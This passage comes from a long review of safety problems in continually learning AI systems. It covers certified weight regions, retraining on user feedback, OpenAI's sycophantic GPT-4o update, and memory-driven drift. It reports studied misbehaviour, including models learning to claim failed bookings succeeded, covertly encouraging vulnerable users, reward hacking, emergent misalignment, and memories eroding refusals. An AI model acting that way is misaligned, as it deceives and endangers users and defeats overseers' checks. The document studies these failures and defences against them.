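In a related ICML 2026 paper, *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli present CertAlign, which restricts updates to weights that provably preserve the agent's earlier behaviour. They tested it on Frozen Lake and on Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a simulated spacecraft. Of the methods they compared, only CertAlign preserved the earlier behaviour both provably and in practice, and the agents could still learn something new.

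### One certificate for an endless sequence

A fixed region makes the inductive argument short. The first model is inside the region, and projection keeps each later model inside it, whatever data it learned from. Since every model in the region meets the specification, every model in the sequence does too. Scrivens's ceiling on gates that classify updates doesn't apply, because a sound region never admits an unsafe update.

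One certificate can also cover a million personal copies, as long as they all start inside the same region and use the same projection. Copies can be merged by averaging their weights, because the average of two sets of weights inside a box is also inside it. As with a gate, the projection must run somewhere the system can't edit.

Overseers can spend their whole error budget on the one certificate. They still have to estimate average behaviour from a limited number of test cases, but one set is enough for the whole region because the program finds the worst result anywhere in the box for each case. The cases must be fresh ones that played no part in choosing the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allow for chance with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a measured average may be from the true one. For N cases and a probability β of a wrong certificate, they add

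√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

to the measured error rate. With 10,000 cases and a 5% error budget, this adds 1.2 percentage points. Certifying a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 this way would take about 150 million cases, even if the model never failed. A certificate that allows no failures anywhere in the box needs only about 30,000, as in the first check of a budget spent all at once. Either way, overseers pay this cost once instead of after every update.

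Limiting updates also has a practical benefit. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is the loss of certification, since test reports and security reviews all refer to one exact file. It describes a language model that updates its own weights while its released file, which stores the weights in a compressed 4-bit form, stays the same. The paper proves that training can't move the weights outside the set that keeps the file the same. This proof covers only the file, so it doesn't show that the running model still behaves as it did in the tests.

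A fixed region can rule out useful updates because all later learning has to stay inside it. In the two-weight example, w₁ can never fall below 1, so the filter will always block requests that have only the first sign. If that sign turns out to be harmless on its own, the filter can't learn to allow those requests. Weights of 0.5 and 2 would allow them and still meet both of the overseers' requirements, but those weights lie outside the box.

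### Moving the region as the model learns

Overseers can free the filter by computing a new box around its current weights of 1 and 2, with w₁ ranging from 0 to 2 and w₂ from 1 to 3. Every setting in this box still meets both requirements, and weights of 0.5 and 2 are now available. If overseers repeat this whenever the model nears the edge of its box, there is no limit on how far it can eventually move. But each new box needs a new proof, which may require test data from old tasks. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tried this with stored examples, which greatly improved learning in the harder digit tests. If overseers keep using the same examples, they face the problem of reused test cases again.

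Scrivens uses a ball instead of a box and needs only two numbers to set its size. The margin m is how far the current system is from breaking a rule, such as the closest that a robot comes to an obstacle. The Lipschitz constant L is the most that the behaviour can change for each unit of change in the weights. The ball's radius is

r = m/L

If the weights move less than r, the behaviour changes by less than L × r, which equals m, so the system can't break the rule. To check an update, the gate only has to measure how far the new weights are from the centre. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports that this took 0.01 milliseconds for a robot controller with 240 weights, compared with 410 milliseconds for a simulation of the robot.

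The guarantee is unconditional only if L has been proved rather than estimated. Scrivens gives a proved value for controllers with up to 17,408 weights. For the largest, the proved L was 6,533, while the estimate from measurements was 8.5. The proved ball therefore had less than 1/700 of the radius that the estimate would have allowed.

In the test on GPT-2, a small language model OpenAI released in 2019, Scrivens added an adapter with 147,456 trainable weights and defined safety as keeping perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, below twice its starting value. Scrivens estimated L from random changes in 100 directions and multiplied the estimate by five as a precaution. All 50 random settings tested inside the resulting ball passed, and the gate would have accepted about 35% of safe updates.

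This is weak evidence that the radius was right. The formula would have given a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53. Of the 100 settings tested outside the ball, 92 passed too. Training also moves the model in directions that change its behaviour quickly, which random trials may miss. A model can also predict text very well and still give dangerous advice.

Scrivens also derives a formula for L in language models with adapters. By this calculation, a ball has room for about 3.5 training steps in a model with GPT-2's dimensions and 2.3 in one with the dimensions of Qwen-7B, which has about 7 billion weights. Even these figures may be too high, because they appear to leave out how much later layers amplify a change, which Scrivens's full derivation includes. Scrivens says that computing a usable bound for large models is an open engineering problem. Until someone solves it, the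 guarantee for these models remains conditional.

Re-centring worked well for a simulated robot arm. Over ten successive balls, the weights moved about 17 times the radius of the first ball, performance improved and the safety margin nearly doubled. Re-centring worked less well with obstacles, because the best movements passed close to them. In a typical run with obstacles, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001, the balls shrank, and the arm hardly improved after the fifth ball. In one of five such runs, the gate accepted six unsafe updates in 400 checks, although in theory it should accept none. The most likely explanation is that the estimate of L was too low.

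Scrivens then trained an adapter on Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps. The ball covered 158 of them, and the other 42 each required a new safety check and a new centre. In total, the weights moved 234 times the ball's radius. The safety check consisted of ten hostile prompts, and the model passed every time. In a second run with 50 prompts, it failed 20 of 49 checks and was still failing at the end. Scrivens takes the second run as evidence that the ball works with any safety check. The second run also shows that passing every check in the first was weak evidence that the model was safe.

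A fixed region is therefore the better choice when overseers can roughly predict what the model will need to learn. Re-centring suits open-ended learning, but overseers need an error budget again whenever the new check relies on tests or estimates. Re-centring also permits more drift, because behaviour that the specification leaves out can change further with each move, even though every new region has to meet the same specification.

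### Limits of the proof

Model size is the most obvious limit. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a small image network and the final layers of larger systems. Because the calculated ranges widen with depth, the search may allow almost no change to a deep network's early layers. A proof for a small adapter or final layer also holds only if the rest of the model never changes.

Better methods could raise that limit, but they would not make the specification cover more situations. A certificate covers the model's average behaviour over one distribution of inputs, and users can change that distribution without changing the weights. In the filter example, someone could write a dangerous request with neither warning sign. Its score would be 0 anywhere in the box, so the filter would let it through. *Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning* (2026) likewise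 distinguishes exact limits on outputs for declared inputs from claims about behaviour on other inputs, which need further assumptions.

*Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (Ariq and Shahid, 2026) describes a gate that can accept part of an update. The gate compares the old and new models on stored inputs and picks the largest tested fraction of the update that keeps every measured change within a limit. To extend the result to other inputs, Ariq and Shahid have to assume that the stored inputs represent them well and that behaviour doesn't change too sharply between similar inputs. They don't claim that the gate makes the system safe in general.

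Projection also does not constrain memory or context, which can change behaviour while the weights stay the same. Overseers could include notes in the test inputs, but the guarantee would cover only the kinds of notes they had sampled, and an assistant that writes its own notes may produce very different ones after a year.

The method also needs a specification that a computer can calculate from the model's outputs. "Blocks requests with both warning signs" is easy to write as an inequality, but nobody knows how to write "does not want to deceive its overseers" that way. A model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 could also be well inside the certified region, because such rare failures barely change an average.

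## Handling data that users and the model itself supply

If developers can't prove that every weight setting a model might reach is safe, the data used to update it matters a great deal. After release, much of that data comes from people reacting to the model. A chatbot that flatters its users will later learn from people who have got used to flattery, so each update affects the data for the next one.

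### When retraining settles down

A bank that expects a customer to default on a loan charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative because they change the outcomes they are about. Developers usually respond to the changed data by retraining. The paper gives conditions under which repeated retraining leads to a performatively stable model, one that further retraining would leave unchanged.

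Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that people produce while a model with weights θ is in use. Each round of retraining picks the weights with the lowest average loss ℓ on data from the previous model:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

Whether this process converges depends on three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity of the data, is the most that D(θ) can shift for each unit of change in the weights.
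- β, the smoothness of the loss, is the most that its slope can change for each unit of change in the weights or the data.
- γ, the strong convexity of the loss, is the least that it curves upwards. If γ is above zero, the loss has the shape of a bowl with a single lowest point.

Retraining converges to a unique stable model if ε < γ/β. If two models' weights are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the two losses differ by at most βεd. Each loss curves upwards by at least γ, so their lowest points are at most βεd/γ apart. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. This factor is less than 1 when ε < γ/β, so the distance shrinks every round and every starting point leads to the same model.

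Suppose a single number θ sets how flattering a chatbot is, and its developer tries to match the level y that users prefer, with the loss ½(y − θ)². This loss has smoothness β = 1 and strong convexity γ = 1, so retraining converges if ε, the sensitivity of users' preferences to θ, is below 1. If users get used to flattery and come to prefer a level of 2 + 0.5θ, then ε is 0.5. Starting from θ = 0, retraining moves θ to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, halving the remaining distance to 4 each time. If users instead prefer 2 + 1.5θ, then ε is 1.5, and retraining moves θ to 2, 5, 9.5 and 16.25, with no limit to its growth.

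A stable model isn't necessarily acceptable. In the example, retraining settles at 4 even if the overseers would allow no more than 3. A stable model may not even be good by the developer's own measure. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model has the highest loss of any model, when each is judged on the data it produces.

The theorem doesn't cover large neural networks because their loss isn't strongly convex, or shaped like a single bowl. Swapping two units in a network, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the behaviour, so the lowest point can't be unique. Perdomo and colleagues prove that without strong convexity, retraining can jump back and forth forever, however small ε is. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) extends the convergence result to retraining by small gradient steps. This is closer to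 how language models learn, but the result still requires strong convexity. Both results also assume that the same model always produces the same data, whereas users also change for reasons unrelated to the model.

The theorem can't rule out that a language model will run away, but this doesn't show that one will. Developers could roughly estimate the sensitivity by giving two versions of a model to different groups of users and comparing the resulting conversations.

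### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described in detail how user feedback contributed to a bad update of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The company's first post on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Its fuller account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

After launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI often updated it by testing many small changes separately and then combining them into one model. The April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and one change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

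Automated tests of the combined model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than those impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

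The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good.

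The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same evidence as the training. OpenAI rewarded the model for pleasing users, then took users' approval as a sign that the update was good. Testing each change separately didn't help either, because the fault came from the combination. Overseers of a model that learns continually would also have less time to notice such a fault. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem. In that time, Cursor's five-hour cycle could produce 14 more checkpoints, each trained on conversations with the one before.

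### Learning from what programmers accept

Cursor has trained on user feedback in two products. Besides Composer, its coding agent, it has Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain Tab's reward with a simplified version. The model earns 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

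0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns the most reward by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The actual reward also depends on a suggestion's size and whether the model could jump elsewhere in the code to suggest more.

This kind of training needs data from the checkpoint it is about to change. Older data come from a different model and would bias the update unless corrected. Cursor therefore has to deploy each checkpoint before it can compute the next one, and a full round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. A slow gate would delay both learning and release. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

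Composer is trained with rewards based on users' responses to longer pieces of work. In an A/B test, its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Composer also learned to produce invalid commands and ask needless questions. These were cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted.

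Jackson and colleagues' argument that real users expose such hacks holds only for faults that users notice. A programmer who accepts code with a hidden security flaw sends the same signal as one who accepts sound code. Feedback may improve as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge complete results, but users will also give feedback less often.

### Learning which users to mislead

About five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied faults that users don't notice (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta, and used other language models to play the users. Each round of training made conversations with good ratings more likely and those with bad ratings less likely.

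Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or commit violence, because those users rated encouragement highly.

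The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-style conversations vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and encouraged them, while behaving properly with the other 98%. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training. A failure-rate limit would not have caught this unless the test set included such vulnerable users.

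The experiments involved no real people, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of their simulated feedback was unrealistic. The GPT-4o case later provided evidence from a commercial product that thumbs-up data can contribute to sycophancy. It did not provide evidence that a model will single out vulnerable users.

More recent work suggests that people's preference for agreement is weaker than this history implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

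However, the source of the feedback made a large difference. When a user made a mistaken claim about morals or personal relationships, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators from five countries to study differences in values. Feedback on a released product is probably more like the votes in Chatbot Arena.

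Even a weak preference for agreement can have a large effect over many updates. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, to a first approximation, training increases agreement with a user's belief whenever agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than other answers. Suppose a model starts by agreeing with half of its users' false claims, and each update raises the odds of agreement by 5%. After 100 updates, it would agree with 99% of those claims. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty for agreement that would stop sycophancy from increasing. Developers could add this penalty to the reward, but they would need a reliable way to recognise when an answer agrees with the user.

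### What harmless-looking data can do

Training can also damage a model when nothing in the reward favours bad behaviour. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained safety-tuned models on 100 ordinary, harmless examples. Before this training, the models complied with almost none of the harmful requests in a standard test. Afterwards they complied with up to 85.7%, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. A gate that tested only for useful skills would have missed most of the damage.

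Guo and colleagues found that the signal for refusing was still present in the network, but a stronger signal for complying overrode it in the final layers. This explains why a few safety examples could restore the refusals. Even without retraining, starting the model's reply with a refusal-style phrase could halve the rate of harmful answers.

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including telling users to electrocute themselves and calling for humanity to be wiped out. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

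The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. It apparently depended on what the examples implied about the intentions behind the code. A filter that checks only the code could not tell the two datasets apart. This is a worry for a coding assistant that learns from whatever users accept, since it could gather insecure code without anyone intending it. But that code would be mixed with a lot of sound code, unlike in the original experiment.

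Researchers have since produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice, on reward hacking in harmless tasks, and even on individually innocuous examples, such as statements of aesthetic preference. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared these cases in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* by training eight openly available models on 13 datasets. They used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out items from the same subject area as the training data and checked that the models hadn't just become less competent. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no effect.

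Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. A gate based on a single misalignment score could therefore let through an update that reduced toxic language but made the model more deceptive. Overseers would do better to set a separate limit for each behaviour, though this would require more tests and leave a smaller share of the error budget for each behaviour.

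Researchers have not agreed on why such narrow training has such broad effects. One theory is that the model already contains something like a villainous character, learned from its original training text, and that the new examples strengthen it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers good evidence for this. It identified a small set of directions in the network's internal activity that several kinds of misalignment shared. Blocking these directions throughout training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an untouched model raised it as high as 45.4%.

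*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises a different explanation, in which general misalignment is a more stable solution for training to find than a bad habit confined to one task. If so, changing the training settings may not help much. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried various learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong case of a model that fitted the data equally well while staying better aligned.

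### Screening the data

The obvious defence is to remove bad examples before the model learns from them. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reject conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully, which often helped, but not reliably. In the therapy-style conversations, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began talking users out of their trips, for example by commenting on the weather in New York. This behaviour got past the filter and would be harder for anyone to notice than the lies.

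Other filters estimate how an example will affect the model. *DataShield* (2026) describes one that measures how far each example shifts activity in the layer most important for safety towards complying with requests. This lets it pick out examples that look harmless but would weaken refusals.

Screening is harder after release because the data arrive gradually. A company that sells fine-tuning can examine a customer's whole dataset before training starts. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an attacker could feed examples to a continually learning agent one at a time, which would make them much harder to detect. Overseers could reduce this problem by screening the data in whole batches, although an attacker could spread the examples over several batches. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed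 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Overseers therefore have to test the updated model even when they trust the filter.

### Mixing in safety examples

Developers can also add examples of good behaviour to each update, which is called replay when the examples come from earlier training. Results from Guo and colleagues suggest that a small number of these examples could be enough to repair weakened refusals. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests giving a model that learns from use a short course of training in good character each day before it returns to service.

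Replay worked much less well for Williams and colleagues, who found that safety examples hardly reduced the harmful behaviour even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. This is probably because the simulated users kept rewarding the harmful behaviour, whereas ordinary training had weakened refusals only as a side effect. Replay can repair accidental damage, but if the reward itself is wrong, developers have to change it.

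The safety examples also improved the models' scores on standard safety tests, even where the harmful behaviour remained. Overseers should therefore test with examples unlike the ones used for replay. Clarke and colleagues also found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026) that adding clean data can make poisoned data more harmful.

### Selecting examples by gradient size

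In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (April 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues tried to protect a model without using safety examples. Their method uses the gradient of each training example, the change in the weights that training on it would produce. A large gradient means the model's usual answer is far from the example's. The researchers suspected that learning from such examples would undo safety training.

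Bach and colleagues measured the damage using a safety basin, the region of weight settings around the original model in which it still refuses harmful requests. Small random changes to the weights hardly affect safety inside the basin, but safety collapses abruptly at the edge. Unlike a certified region, a basin is established by measurement, without proof. They changed the weights by various amounts in 100 random directions and tested the model each time. The basin score is roughly the average percentage of harmful requests that the altered models still resisted.

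They then trained two models on 3,000 examples from a harmless set of 15,000 instructions and answers, choosing the examples in three different ways.

| Examples used | Qwen-2.5-7B: basin score | Qwen-2.5-7B: harmful requests answered | LLaMA-3.1-8B: basin score | LLaMA-3.1-8B: harmful requests answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |
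| Random choice | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Gradients closest to the median | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |

A person screening the data for dangerous content would have had no reason to remove the examples with the largest gradients. Many asked for a classification or a short factual answer, and the answers averaged only 11.5 tokens, whereas the models normally replied at length.

The full method discards examples with unusually high or low loss, then keeps the 20% of each batch whose gradients are closest to the median. Bach and colleagues tested it on three models that learned four tasks in a row: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, the method reduced the share of harmful requests answered from 36.7% with ordinary training to 10.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B, from 44.2% to 18.3% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, and from 16.6% to 6.0%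 for Qwen3-4B. Performance on the tasks improved for the two Qwen models and hardly changed for LLaMA. Training took about 50% longer.

Limiting the size of every gradient, instead of dropping the examples with large ones, reduced the figure for Qwen-2.5-7B only to 31.2%, so the content of those examples seems to matter as well as the size of the steps. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients made all three models even safer, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points.

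Guo and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with this method. They selected examples by gradient direction, and the examples that conflicted least with safety did about as much damage as random ones. Size may be a better guide than direction, or the result may depend on the models and training settings. Nobody has tested gradient selection on a long stream of real user data. These experiments also used harmless data, and an attacker could write harmful examples with moderate gradients.

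Gradient selection slows the loss of safety but doesn't stop it. In the first experiment, the best selection left Qwen-2.5-7B with 83% of its original basin score. If every later dataset reduced the score in the same proportion, 16% would remain after ten datasets. Real losses may level off or speed up, and four tasks are too few to show which.

A falling basin score could also warn overseers that the next update might be dangerous. An ordinary test might miss this, because safety collapses suddenly at the edge of the basin and a model near the edge may refuse almost as reliably as one in the middle. But measuring the score takes a lot of computation. With 100 directions, ten sizes of change in each and 520 test requests, the model would have to generate 520,000 answers per checkpoint. Random directions may also miss the one in which users' data are pushing the model.

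## Checking changes held in memory and context

Limits on the weights and careful selection of training data can't stop a system from changing for the worse through the notes it stores.

### How stored notes change behaviour

A system with memory repeats a cycle of reading, acting and writing. Let Mₜ be the notes it holds when a request xₜ arrives. A search program R picks the few notes that seem most relevant, and the model answers using the request and those notes together:

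yₜ = model(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ))

The system then receives feedback rₜ. A writing program W, which is often the same model with different instructions, turns the episode into new or revised notes:

Mₜ₊₁ = W(Mₜ, xₜ, yₜ, rₜ)

R and W make up the memory part of the update mechanism that Pacchiardi and colleagues describe. They form a feedback loop in which each output affects the notes and the notes affect later outputs. A mistake that receives good feedback can therefore enter the notes as advice for later outputs.

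Suppose an online shop lets its assistant refund purchases within 30 days. The assistant saves one note per session.

| Session | Notes retrieved | What the assistant does | Note it saves |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Refunds a mug that arrived broken | "Refunded broken mug. Five stars." |
| 2 | The mug note | Refunds a jacket bought four months ago | "Refunded old jacket. Five stars. Quick refunds please customers." |
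| 3 | Both notes | Offers a refund to someone who only asked when a parcel would arrive | "Offered refund for late parcel. Five stars." |

All three notes are accurate, and the first refund was correct. A reviewer would have no reason to reject the mug note, yet it helped cause the mistake in session 2. Tests of the release version, which has no notes, would not reveal that mistake or the one in session 3.

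In 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues described in-context reward hacking, in which a model with fixed weights uses feedback in its context to pursue its goal more effectively and causes harmful side effects along the way. For example, a model whose job is to increase engagement on Twitter rereads its old posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which also makes them more toxic. Tests made up of separate questions miss this because the harm comes from the feedback loop, which can continue for months if the model has long-term memory.

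### Experiments with memory, tools and workflows

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for harm that arises as agents improve themselves. In one experiment, a coding agent worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote summaries of useful strategies. The researchers then asked it for harmful programs. With the summaries in its context, it refused 54.4% of these requests, down from 99.4%. The attack success rate rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so many of the requests it no longer refused still didn't produce the harmful result.

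In another experiment similar to the shop example, researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which some shortcut had earned good feedback. They then gave seven models a new request for which the shortcut was wrong. On average, the models acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases, but never did so without the history. When a user had been shot, one medical assistant offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Because the researchers designed the histories to encourage the shortcut, the result shows that the effect is possible but doesn't measure how common it is.

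They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By contrast, models that trained their own weights on tasks they had generated became less safe gradually. This was a single simulation with few test requests, but it suggests that overseers can't rely on a gradual decline to warn them of a problem in memory.

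Agents can store programs as well as notes. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks, in which a tool made for a harmless task might be reused in a riskier one. Averaged over eight models, 65.5% of the later tasks ended unsafely, either because the tool had a flaw or because the agent used it without a necessary check. In a separate example, an agent made a tool for finding personal details in customer data, then used it on medical data. The output still included ages and postal codes, which could identify patients.

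Automatic changes to an agent's workflow had a similar effect. After 20 rounds of optimisation for coding performance, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow looked innocuous. It generated three answers and combined them through a selection step, but that step tended to favour detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request can be the most dangerous.

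Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested seven models with memories drawn only from harmless tasks. All seven carried out more harmful requests afterwards, on all three sets of tests. For web-browsing tasks, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The memories mostly described how to finish a task, not when to refuse one, and retrieving more of them made behaviour worse. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but made the agents less successful at harmless tasks.

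Some of these agents had seemed safe only because they were incompetent, which is the problem Armstrong raised. The researchers examined cases where memory turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In up to 17% of the web cases and 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the main cause was that the agent had learned from its memory how to format its output correctly. A few notes were enough to let it complete a harmful task that it had previously failed.

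To measure the effect of memory, researchers have to separate it from changes in the requests. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested an email agent on 1,867 messages from an Enron mailbox, written before the energy company collapsed. Violations such as leaks of private information accumulated even when the agent had no memory, partly because the emails became more sensitive. The researchers therefore saved snapshots of the memory as it grew and gave the agent the same 40 requests with each snapshot. They counted a violation only if a copy of the agent without memory answered the same request safely and the unsafe content came from retrieved notes.

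In simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar's office, violation rates reached 30–50% for memory systems that searched widely through old material. A system that favoured recent messages often stayed between 10% and 20%. The researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot, so these rates are higher than ordinary use would produce, but randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend.

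The researchers found the same trend in agents that write code and run commands, using newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each agent had a saved note describing a workflow that would expose passwords or similar credentials. The researchers left this note unchanged and added up to 20,000 tokens of routine, harmless developer conversations to memory. Violations increased in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent warned about the unsafe workflow.

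More training before release may not help much. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool on mathematics problems. The scoring deducted 0.7 units for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. On a hard problem, using the tool therefore gave a higher expected score if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. The table shows performance on hard problems before and after the models worked through five easy ones.

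| Model | Tool use before | Tool use after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on preferred answers | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with a reward | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

Both trained versions started out more accurate than the original Qwen model and ended up less accurate. Han and colleagues call this an alignment tipping process. Skipping a useful tool is a much smaller failure than pursuing a harmful goal, but five easy problems were enough to undo the benefit of the training.

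### Long conversations

Text that accumulates within one conversation can also weaken safeguards. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows, in a statement quoted by the news report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. The company explained that ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. Training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer, so developers can reduce at least part of the problem through training.

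A long context can change a model's opinions too. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after various activities. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions. Grok 4 did so in 27.2% of cases on political questions after in-depth reading. Answers given with an empty context are therefore a poor guide to answers given later, though changing one's mind after hearing an argument isn't necessarily a fault.

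A check also has to test how a model acts, because its actions can change even when its stated views don't. In conversations where another model tried to persuade them, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed their stated views early, but their choices of action kept changing as the conversation went on. After doing web research, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 1.7% of cases and its actions in 9.9%, so a check that only asked for its views would have missed most of the change.

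Clearing the context also has risks, because a request may look harmless without the conversation that preceded it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, short factual notes that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. In tests where warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 52% in those involving harm to others. Tests should therefore include the notes meant to make the system safer.

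### Advantages of text

Written memory is much easier to check than weights. People can read it, filters can search it for forbidden material, and a standard comparison program can list the lines that an update added or removed. Overseers can also delete a note, although other notes written under its influence may remain. In the shop example, deleting the jacket note would leave the parcel note, which the system might never have written without the jacket note. To find such notes, overseers need a log of which notes the system had retrieved each time it wrote a new one.

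Because changes in text are easy to isolate, a gate can examine each one before it takes effect. *DoppelVet* (2026) describes a gate that compares each proposed version of an agent with its predecessor. Over ten rounds of self-updates, agents without the gate adopted a harmful update in 47.4% of runs, compared with 0.9% for agents with it. The gate also preserved 89.6% of the opportunities for safe updates. On one benchmark, it ranked an unsafe case as riskier than a safe one 97% of the time, but on another that used retail tasks, it did so only 69% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Ten rounds are too few to show whether comparing each version only with its predecessor allows bio-creep, in which small declines add up over many updates.

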